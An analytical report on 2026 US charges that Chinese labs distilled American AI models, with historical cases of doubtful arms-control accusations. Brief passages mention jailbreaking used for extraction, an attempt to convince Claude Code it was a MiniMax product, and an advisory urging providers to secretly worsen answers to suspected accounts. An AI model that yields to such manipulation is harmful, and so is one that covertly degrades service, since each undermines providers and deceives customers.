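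Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. The bill would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and list the entities responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Members introduced it on April 15, so the February complaints may have prompted it. Kratsios's memorandum can't have, because he sent it to federal agencies on April 23.

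According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, Kratsios described the coordinated use of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (using prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). He cited "information" that he did not publish. The memorandum therefore gave outsiders reason to believe that the government agreed with the companies, but no new evidence to test any part of the charge.

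Kratsios had accused entities based in China, not the Chinese state. But Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported an accusation against "China-backed actors," and The Next Web wrote that the White House had accused China. Within a day, readers could reasonably think that Washington had accused the Chinese state.

The State Department then ordered its diplomats to warn other governments about the alleged thefts, as iTnews' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* reports. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same companies Anthropic named in its complaint.

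### The charge against Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16. The company said K3 was competitive with the best American models but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

Six days later, Kratsios made the most specific accusation yet. He wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that in Thailand the company had used Nvidia GB300 systems, which American rules forbid selling to Chinese companies. Proving this separate charge about chips would not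 show that K3 learned anything from Fable.

Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and State Department official Jacob Helberg soon made similar claims. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. OpenAI has its own account records, so his hesitation suggests that such questions can take more than a week to answer.

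Bessent published no test result, key or error rate to support his remark about watermarks in Chinese models. Anthropic's watermark is too recent to be the one he meant. He may have meant another provider's watermark, or used the word loosely for models whose output resembles Claude's or identifies them as Claude.

### Was there time to distill Fable?

Some researchers doubted the charge. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, objected that K3 came out 15 days after Fable became available on July 1, which left very little time to collect a large set of answers, train an enormous model on them, and test the result. Noqta (2026), a technology site, also gives July 1 as Fable's launch date. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert questioned how much distillation can explain.

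That date is wrong. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it three days later and restored it on July 1. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) describes it as the first model of its class that ordinary Claude users could try. On the afternoon of June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone.

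| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | 37 |
| June 12 | Anthropic disables it for all customers | 34 |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores it | 15 |
| July 16 | Moonshot launches K3 | 0 |

Moonshot could therefore have used Fable for a total of about 18 days, and could have had some of its answers more than a month before K3 launched. Three days in June would have been enough to collect many answers. Collecting a million in that time would take about four requests a second, or less than one a minute from each of 300 accounts. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that a prepared laboratory could start almost at once.

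The correct dates make the charge possible, but Fable's answers could only have gone into the later stages of K3's training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. K3's training data reportedly stops in early 2026, so Moonshot probably completed most of the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text, before Fable existed.

Zvi Mowshowitz comes to a similar view in *On Kimi K3*, a review written shortly after the model's launch. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, is part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story." He puts K3 about six months behind the best closed models, and thinks the gap is smaller in later-stage training, where distillation would help, than in the first stage. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities placed K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese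 models. If that's right, there was no sudden jump that needs Fable to explain it, though earlier distillation may have helped set the trend.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI official who now works at OpenAI, also doubts that distillation can account for K3's performance, according to Mowshowitz. He judged K3 roughly equal to the best public models of early 2026 on long coding tasks. Ball's employer has accused Chinese companies of distillation, so he had little to gain by saying this.

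Another clue is K3's weakness at computer security. One tester found that it did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security tests, which is odd for a strong coding model. Fable refuses many security requests, so a model that learned from Fable's answers might lack practice in those tasks. But another user reported the same weakness in every open-weight model he had tried, and a third suggested that Moonshot had left security tasks out of the training data. If 60% of models distilled from Fable and 40% of other open-weight models were weak at security, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 50% suspicion of distillation only to 60%.

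Even if Moonshot distilled Claude, Kratsios may have named the wrong Claude model. Kimi K2.5 was already calling itself Claude in January 2026, five months before Fable's launch. The agencies that took up the charge in September said Moonshot had drawn on American models since at least mid-2025. K3 could have picked up its resemblance to Claude from any of those models or from Moonshot's earlier ones.

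"Moonshot distilled Fable" therefore covers more than one claim. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Moonshot collected Fable's answers, 80% sure that it used them to train K3 if it collected them, and 30% sure that K3 would be clearly worse without them if it used them. For that person, the charge as Kratsios worded it, which requires only the first two claims, is 72% likely. The version that many people heard, that K3 is good because of Fable, also requires the third and is only about 22% likely.

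Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing the number of Fable requests from accounts it ties to Moonshot, separately for June 9 to 12 and July 1 to 16. If almost all of them came in July, the doubters would have a much better case. If hundreds of thousands came in June, their timing objection would fail. An auditor could confirm the counts without seeing what anyone had asked.

### The advisory of September 8

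The advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA is the most detailed of the government's accusations. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement," as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

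SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the agencies' allegations against each company. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and K2 on data from GPT-4o. CyberScoop counts 18 American models among Moonshot's sources. According to the agencies, Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and its handling of multi-step tasks, StepFun organized its access around pools of employee accounts, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning. They say MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

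Some of this repeats Anthropic's February complaint. MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours appears in both, as do DeepSeek's prompts asking Claude to imagine its reasoning and the proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. The agencies and Anthropic are probably not independent sources on those points. The claims about Gemini and Grok must come from elsewhere. The agencies also describe the Chinese developers' own systems for routing requests and removing identifying data. A provider would see only the effects of such systems, so the agencies may have had inside information or inferred the systems from the traffic.

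The models' release dates raise a problem with the charge against DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld and CyberScoop, the campaign supplied data for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, and its targets included Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four American models came out, so their answers can't have helped train the original R1 and V3. They could have helped train later versions with the same names, such as R1-0528 and V3.2, which the agencies may have meant. The agencies also list GPT-4 models, which were available early enough to help train the originals.

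DeepSeek reported that the final training run for the original V3 cost about $5.6 million, a figure that alarmed investors in January 2025. The agencies called it misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. But the tokens themselves are not very expensive. At $75 per million tokens, the price of the most expensive Claude model's output in mid-2025, ten billion tokens would cost $750,000, and DeepSeek may have paid much less through resellers. The larger omission is what the American companies had spent on making their models' answers good, which doesn't appear in the accounts of any developer that trains on those answers. The $5.6 million also left out DeepSeek's own earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged when it published the figure.

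The agencies said only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." SecureWorld notes that this was an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop's summary, Beijing's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. If the agencies used "likely" as American intelligence analysts are supposed to, they meant a probability of 55% to 80%. Someone 90% sure that the companies did it would then be 50% to 72% sure that they did it with the government's knowledge.

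Officials' awareness of distillation would not by itself break a no-theft pledge, but tacit encouragement is a harder case. Few people would call it support if officials praised a laboratory's progress and asked no questions, but most would if officials gave the laboratory money or computing power because they knew it was distilling American models. A pledge would need to specify where the line falls between these cases, and the advisory doesn't establish which of them happened.

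Bessent dropped the agencies' hedging the same day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that he said "the Chinese distill our models" in a talk in Dallas on September 8. His statement covers all of China's developers, including many that no agency had accused.

The advisory also affects people who have nothing to do with China. It recommends that companies secretly worsen their models' answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that any ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected will get worse answers without being told. Because the accusation is secret, it can't damage a pledge, but the customer also has no chance to dispute it.

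### Evidence since September

In October, Anthropic reported on the defenses it had introduced against large-scale extraction. According to Zhou, the company said these defenses had cut the amount of reasoning a distiller could extract by 90% to 99%, that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that its detection system's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. That rate is low, but a provider checks many accounts. If the rate applied to each account and a provider had 10 million honest ones, it could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. Unless someone reviewed the flags first, those might be a large share of the accounts it banned.

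Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026), published in November, reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found Chinese entities using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on American models' output. This is better evidence than anything the accusers had published, because Chinese organizations wrote the documents and others can look them up. It makes the general accusation of widespread distillation much more credible, and slightly raises the prior probability that any given Chinese laboratory distilled American models. It doesn't replace evidence about a specific model such as K3.

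Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, quotes an unnamed source close to the companies as saying that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation helped delay the release. If that's true, it is strong evidence that Z.AI derived its models from American ones, because better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI would hardly delay a laboratory that wasn't using their models. It supports the September charge against Z.AI more directly than the advisory did. But it rests on one anonymous person, who may not know every reason for the delay, or may prefer to blame American safeguards rather than colleagues.

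### How Beijing replied

China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander," PC Gamer reports. The Chinese government first replied directly to the K3 charge on July 27, through the Ministry of Commerce. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

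The ministry's two claims are hard to reconcile, because if nearly everyone distills other companies' models, it would be surprising if no Chinese company had done so. Its stronger claim is the second, that distillation isn't theft. That is a disagreement about permission, which no provenance test could settle.

The ministry also countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, did use outputs from Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model's weights, so the example shows derivation but not lack of permission. To match the American accusations, Beijing would have to show that an American company had used false accounts to reach a closed Chinese model or had broken an open-weight model's licence.

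On September 9, the day after the advisory, the ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*. The threat was conditional on American action, so an accusation alone would not trigger it. The Foreign Ministry's response was milder. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation on AI.

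China offered no evidence of innocence in any of these replies, so they leave the probability of guilt about where it was.

### What followed, and what was coming anyway

The most serious penalty Washington considered against an accused company predated the 2026 distillation charges. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Officials based the case against DeepSeek on its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, not on distillation. By June 2026, after two rounds of distillation charges, the administration still had not listed the companies because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

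In July, Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" over distillation, but no listing had followed by mid-October. Zhou reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, suggested that companies' own defenses might make government action less urgent.

The talks also continued, and Trump and Xi met in Washington about two weeks after the advisory. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to work on military crisis communications and set up the channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they also planned a separate AI dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November. In November, they reached their agreement on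 keeping humans involved in military decisions.

This is limited evidence against the fear that a public charge will wreck cooperation. Both leaders wanted the summit for trade reasons, and the White House statement shows they were still bargaining over tariffs, coal and rare earths. The two governments had also made no pledge against theft that the charges could have undone. The accusations named companies and only hinted at the government's involvement, which may have made them easier to overlook. We can't tell how Beijing would have reacted if the agencies had written "at the direction of the Chinese government," or whether the two sides would have agreed to more if nobody had been accused.

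Proposals in Congress went further than the administration, though again for mixed reasons. Zhou describes a House bill, introduced on October 1, that would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers or any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. That would cover an American model substantially derived from Qwen or Kimi. Neither measure was law by mid-October. Both bans would apply whether or not the Chinese models were stolen, and lawmakers worried about security or dependence would have had reason to propose them even without the theft accusations.

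The Commerce Department then put a chip rule into effect on November 19, requiring licences for giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times presents the rule as a way to stop these companies from using Nvidia processors that they aren't allowed to import. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the rule and the American laboratories' defenses against distillation as separate pressures. Neither account describes the rule as a penalty for distillation.

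The charges may still have helped the rule along. Anthropic had argued in February that distillation was another reason for export controls, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Kratsios's July charge included the use of Nvidia chips in Thailand, which is close to the practice the rule targets. But Washington had been tightening chip controls for years, and McGuire had called for more before K3 existed. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the charges made such a rule a little easier to defend or brought it forward somewhat.

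The effects on Chinese laboratories are easier to separate by cause. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all access to overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, which would be an effect of the chip rule. Z.AI's delay in November came partly from the American companies' safeguards, while the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says performs as well as some with two or three trillion weights.

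The American companies would have had to build safeguards even without public accusations, because distillers were using their services. The accusations also put pressure on other providers to build them, since a distiller can move to whichever service is least protected. Under the chip rule, a Chinese developer that has never sent Claude a request needs the same licence as one that sent it millions.

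## What doubtful charges did in earlier disputes

The 2026 charges are recent, and there was no pledge they could have wrecked. Older disputes are better evidence of whether false accusations wreck agreements, because the governments had already made commitments, and scientists, defectors and archives have since shown whether most of the charges were true.

### Yellow rain

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies had been using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The United States had protested privately to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979, and went public after all three rejected the charge (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*).

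American officials had three main kinds of evidence. Hmong refugees from Laos and soldiers from Cambodia described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit and bleed. Some handed in leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported finding trichothecenes, poisons made by molds, in some of the samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims. In a February 1982 estimate, American intelligence agencies acknowledged that the evidence of a Soviet role was not scientific proof, but called the case "thoroughly convincing" because the pieces of evidence fitted together.

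The yellow rain charges were discredited over the next few years. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how this happened, largely from declassified telegrams. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the best-known critic of the charges. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs, and one analyst called it "a very clever, clever mixture." But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, no two spots contained the same blend, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a honeybee has digested them. In 1984 Meselson and two bee experts watched wild bees in Thailand cover an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow droppings while flying too high to be easily seen.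 Chinese villagers had mistaken the same kind of shower for poison in 1976.

The chemical evidence was also weak. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, French and Swedish defense laboratories found none either. The Army and British laboratories couldn't confirm the highest reading the Minnesota laboratory had reported, even when they tested portions of the same sample. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of these toxins for years, so stray traces may have contaminated its tests.

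Officials had said that the toxins appeared only in samples from alleged attacks. But a 1987 report from the Army's medical intelligence center listed positive results for 24 of 146 controls, or 16%. Minnesota had found toxins in nearly 40% of about 80 samples from alleged victims. Positive results were therefore only about 2.4 times as common among alleged victims as among controls. If the controls were well matched, a positive result would raise a 50% suspicion to about 70%.

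The interviews were badly designed. An Army team began its questionnaire by asking about the person's health before "this incident," and its interpreters selected only refugees who said they had seen an attack. From 1983 to 1986, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments went back to some of the same people and checked their accounts against those of others from the same places. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos supposedly happened said he had never experienced one. The team looked into 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found medical confirmation for none of them. The government never publicly acknowledged the team's negative conclusions.

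Tucker is less sure than Meselson and Robinson that nothing happened. He notes that bees fly all over the region, yet the reports came from places where Soviet-backed armies were fighting rebels. He also cites a Navy study that found the toxins vanish from leaves in less than a week. *Katz and Singer Yellow Rain* (2022), from the University of Chicago, also notes that the bee theory explains only the yellow showers, while about 30% of the refugees' reports described something else. Meselson and Robinson answer that tear gas, smoke shells, explosives and ordinary disease could account for the rest. Nobody ever recovered a contaminated shell or rocket, which would be very surprising if there had been hundreds of attacks. The charge that the yellow material was a toxin weapon was almost certainly false, but Washington has not withdrawn it.

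No country left the convention over yellow rain, and *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016) put its membership at 175 states. The charge still did some harm. According to Tucker, most of the governments that investigated kept their findings to themselves, partly because they feared the dispute would derail US-Soviet arms control. Critics also accused the Reagan administration of using yellow rain to justify modernizing American chemical weapons. The United States resumed producing them in 1987, after an 18-year halt, though the administration also had other arguments for doing so.

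### Sverdlovsk

Washington made another charge under the same convention at about the same time, and it was true. In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in the Soviet Union, and later versions described an explosion and a thousand deaths from anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Declassified files collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that the CIA at first thought the evidence insufficient. Analysts then reviewed satellite images from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. By 1980 the CIA considered the evidence circumstantial but "compelling."

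Moscow said that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. This was believable because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 on the skin. Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to look at its evidence, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the failure of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened his doubts about another charge from the same agencies. If so, the false charge made a true one harder to believe, as people who demand strong proof would predict.

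The answer came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from an accident at a military installation. Meselson then took a team to the city. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been in early April:

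- Of 66 victims whose home and workplace were known, 60 had lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running from the military site to the southern edge of the city.
- Five of those 60 lived and worked elsewhere, and had come into the strip for the reserve classes, which started on Monday, April 2.
- Animals had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.
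- The wind blew along that line for most of April 2, and during the rest of the month it accounted for fewer than 2% of the readings.

Bad meat would not explain why the cases followed the wind. Autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, which almost never happens in natural outbreaks.

The accusers were still wrong about much. There had been no explosion, the researchers could confirm fewer than 70 deaths, and the spores had escaped because maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. American analysts had also thought the later victims must have eaten contaminated meat, because they didn't know that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram escaped, an amount that could have come from the defensive research the convention allows. American weapons experts thought pounds had escaped, and a Soviet defector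 who had helped run the program said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

Soviet records show how the denial lasted so long. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. The defense minister objected that there had been no accident and that exchanging information would contradict earlier denials. The Foreign Ministry backed down within days. Hoffman concludes that officials lied to foreigners, to one another and even to Mikhail Gorbachev. An official may therefore believe a false denial, which makes denials even weaker evidence than they look.

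A private approach achieved more than public charges had in ten years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain and described the program in detail. The American and British ambassadors privately took this information to the Soviet government in May 1990, and after long negotiations Western experts made their first visits in January 1991. The visits didn't settle the matter because the Soviets went on concealing the program, but the two governments now had evidence too specific for Moscow to simply dismiss.

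Skeptics also made a mistake. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), correctly judged that yellow rain was probably not a violation. But it also argued that a militarily significant violation would need so many people over so many years that hiding one was "almost inconceivable." That argument was mainly about nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union had been hiding a violation of that kind in its biological program since the 1970s. The convention survived both charges, but for much of that time it didn't restrain the Soviet Union, one of its most powerful members.

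### How geology made legal tests look illegal

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union hadn't ratified it but, according to van der Vink and Paine, both observed it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation."

The evidence came from earthquake sensors. An explosion's seismic magnitude rises with the logarithm of its yield, by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, so they could draw a curve relating magnitude to yield and read Soviet yields off it. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and soaks up much of the vibration, while the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and a good conductor. The same bomb therefore looks bigger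 in Kazakhstan. If the difference in magnitude between the sites is B, then

apparent yield = true yield × 10^(B / 0.8)

With a seismic magnitude bias (B) of 0.3, a legal 150-kiloton test looks like one of about 356 kilotons. If analysts correct for only half the bias, it still looks like one of about 231 kilotons.

Correcting the yield estimates looked suspicious to people who already distrusted Moscow. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration introduced a geological correction in 1977 instead of confronting the Soviet Union, making tests that had looked like 300 kilotons legal. The suspicion was reasonable in principle, since an analyst free to choose a correction can choose one that gives the desired answer. Measuring the yields by another method would check the correction.

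Seismologists allowed for geology by using surface waves, which travel through shallower rock than body waves and lose much less energy under Nevada. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the country was testing right up to a limit it was keeping. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, blamed the failure to allow for geology for "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating." The congressional Office of Technology Assessment, in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), reported that statistical studies of Soviet tests found a pattern consistent with compliance.

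Even an unbiased method of estimating yields would have made some permitted tests look like violations. American analysts put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons had a 95% chance of being between 75 and 300. If the errors are symmetrical, half of all tests exactly at the limit would appear to exceed it, and about one in 40 would appear to be more than double it. An accuser who looked only at the largest readings would probably find an apparent violation even if every test complied. The whole distribution of yields is much better evidence. Similarly, a model provenance test is stronger evidence when the accuser also reports the scores of unrelated models.

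The treaty came out of the dispute stronger. The two governments renegotiated its verification between 1982 and 1990. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site with instruments close to the blast, which gave American seismologists a Soviet test of known size to calibrate against. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on June 1, 1990. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. Van der Vink and Paine say the negotiations set useful precedents and changed minds about Soviet compliance. They also argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to keep testing. The charge may therefore have delayed a wider agreement, though such a delay is hard to see.

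### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On August 16, 1997, sensors detected a small seismic event, of about magnitude 3.3, near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic nuclear test site. Less than a year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Early estimates placed the event close to the site, where American satellites had recently recorded activity that looked like test preparations. Before the end of the month, *The Washington Times* reported that US officials suspected a nuclear test.

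The two clues seemed to strengthen each other but were unrelated. Better analysis put the event about 130 kilometers from the test site, under the floor of the Kara Sea. A smaller tremor followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake, and the signals contained the strong sideways-shaking waves that earthquakes produce and explosions mostly don't. Russia said the activity at the site was for experiments too small to set off a nuclear chain reaction. The treaty permits such experiments. By early November, a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA had concluded that the event was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the site. The panel did not determine exactly what the event was, but seismologists have since judged it an earthquake.

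This false alarm lasted less than three months, while the others lasted years. Stations in several countries had recorded the event, so university seismologists could get the data and published their own analyses without waiting for a government to release it. Washington had also asked Moscow for an explanation and never formally declared a violation, so it had little to retract.

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and opponents argued that nobody could reliably detect small tests. Both sides could cite the Kara Sea affair. Supporters could say that the sensors had found a tiny event in a remote sea and scientists had identified it, while opponents could say that the government had taken weeks to work out what it was. The vote mostly followed party lines, so the false alarm probably changed few minds. Russia, the country under suspicion, ratified the treaty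 in 2000.

### The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a no-theft pledge is the promise that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in Washington on September 25, 2015. Each said that his government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." An accuser therefore had to show that a theft had occurred, that the government had conducted or knowingly supported it, and that its purpose was commercial. The presidents agreed to a hotline and regular talks between senior officials, but they set up no inspections.

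The first public doubt came on October 19, when the American security company CrowdStrike said it had detected hackers affiliated with the Chinese government trying to get into its customers' networks, starting on September 26, the day after the announcement. Seven of the targets were technology or pharmaceutical companies. CrowdStrike identified the hackers by their tools and methods, and inferred a commercial purpose from the targets, since drug companies hold few military secrets. Its software had blocked the attempts, so there was no stolen data to show what the hackers wanted. The report was good evidence that Chinese hackers hadn't stopped overnight, but weaker evidence that Beijing meant to break its word, because operations already under way might take weeks to wind down.

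The Obama administration did not declare a violation. The two governments held their first ministerial talks on cybercrime under the deal that December.

In June 2016 another American security company, FireEye, published contrary evidence. The number of network break-ins it attributed to 72 groups it believed were based in China had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than six in May 2016. Hackers getting better at hiding might explain some of the fall. But if the true number had only halved, FireEye would have had to start missing four fifths of the break-ins it would once have caught, which seems unlikely.

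The decline in Chinese hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their September 2015 pledge, which makes it hard to credit the pledge for the decline. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hacking groups, and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014. That indictment named people, victims and methods. Washington was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit. Well-documented accusations may have helped bring about the agreement.

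In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that the Chinese government was still hacking American companies, and in November it said the hacking seemed to have become more frequent and sophisticated. In December the Justice Department indicted two Chinese men, accusing them of working with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that run other companies' computer systems, and through them into dozens of businesses. US officials said publicly that China had broken its 2015 commitment not to hack companies for commercial gain, and Britain and other allies backed the charge. The indictment contained more detail for outsiders to examine than most accusations do, but no court has tested it because the two men were in China.

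Beijing denied the charge, accused the Americans of fabricating it, and called itself a victim of hacking. It could also point to its arrest of several hackers at Washington's request shortly before the 2015 summit. American officials cited intrusions, while Chinese officials cited police cooperation and asked for proof of the American claims. Neither kind of evidence settled whether China was keeping its 2015 pledge against commercial cybertheft, because a government can arrest a few criminals while its own spies go on stealing, and intrusions by criminals or military spies don't break the pledge.

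Neither government formally renounced the commitment. They reaffirmed it in October 2017, but a year later it had little practical force. Washington justified its 2018 tariffs with four findings, including hacking and forced technology transfer, and a trade war would probably have started without the hacking finding. A false accusation doesn't seem to have caused the commitment's decline. The simplest explanation is that Chinese hacking slowed for a time, perhaps while the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, and then picked up again as relations got worse.

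### The China Initiative

False accusations can also do harm that doesn't appear in any treaty. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program to prosecute trade secret theft and spying linked to China. Prosecutors later brought many cases against university researchers for not disclosing Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms, which is not theft.

Several of these prosecutions failed. The government charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his ties to a Beijing university. At his trial in 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information while pursuing him. The jury deadlocked, and the judge later acquitted him. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Department of Energy had not required the disclosures he was accused of omitting.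 In July 2021, they dropped visa fraud charges against five visiting Chinese researchers.

*MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative by December 2021. Only about a quarter of the more than 150 defendants had been convicted, though many of the others were abroad and had never stood trial. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The initiative also prosecuted real attempts at theft. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. A court can therefore sometimes establish a government's role, but this one had the officer in custody because Belgium had arrested and extradited him. The department closed the program in February 2022. The official in charge said that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful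 perception of bias, but denied that bias had driven the prosecutions.

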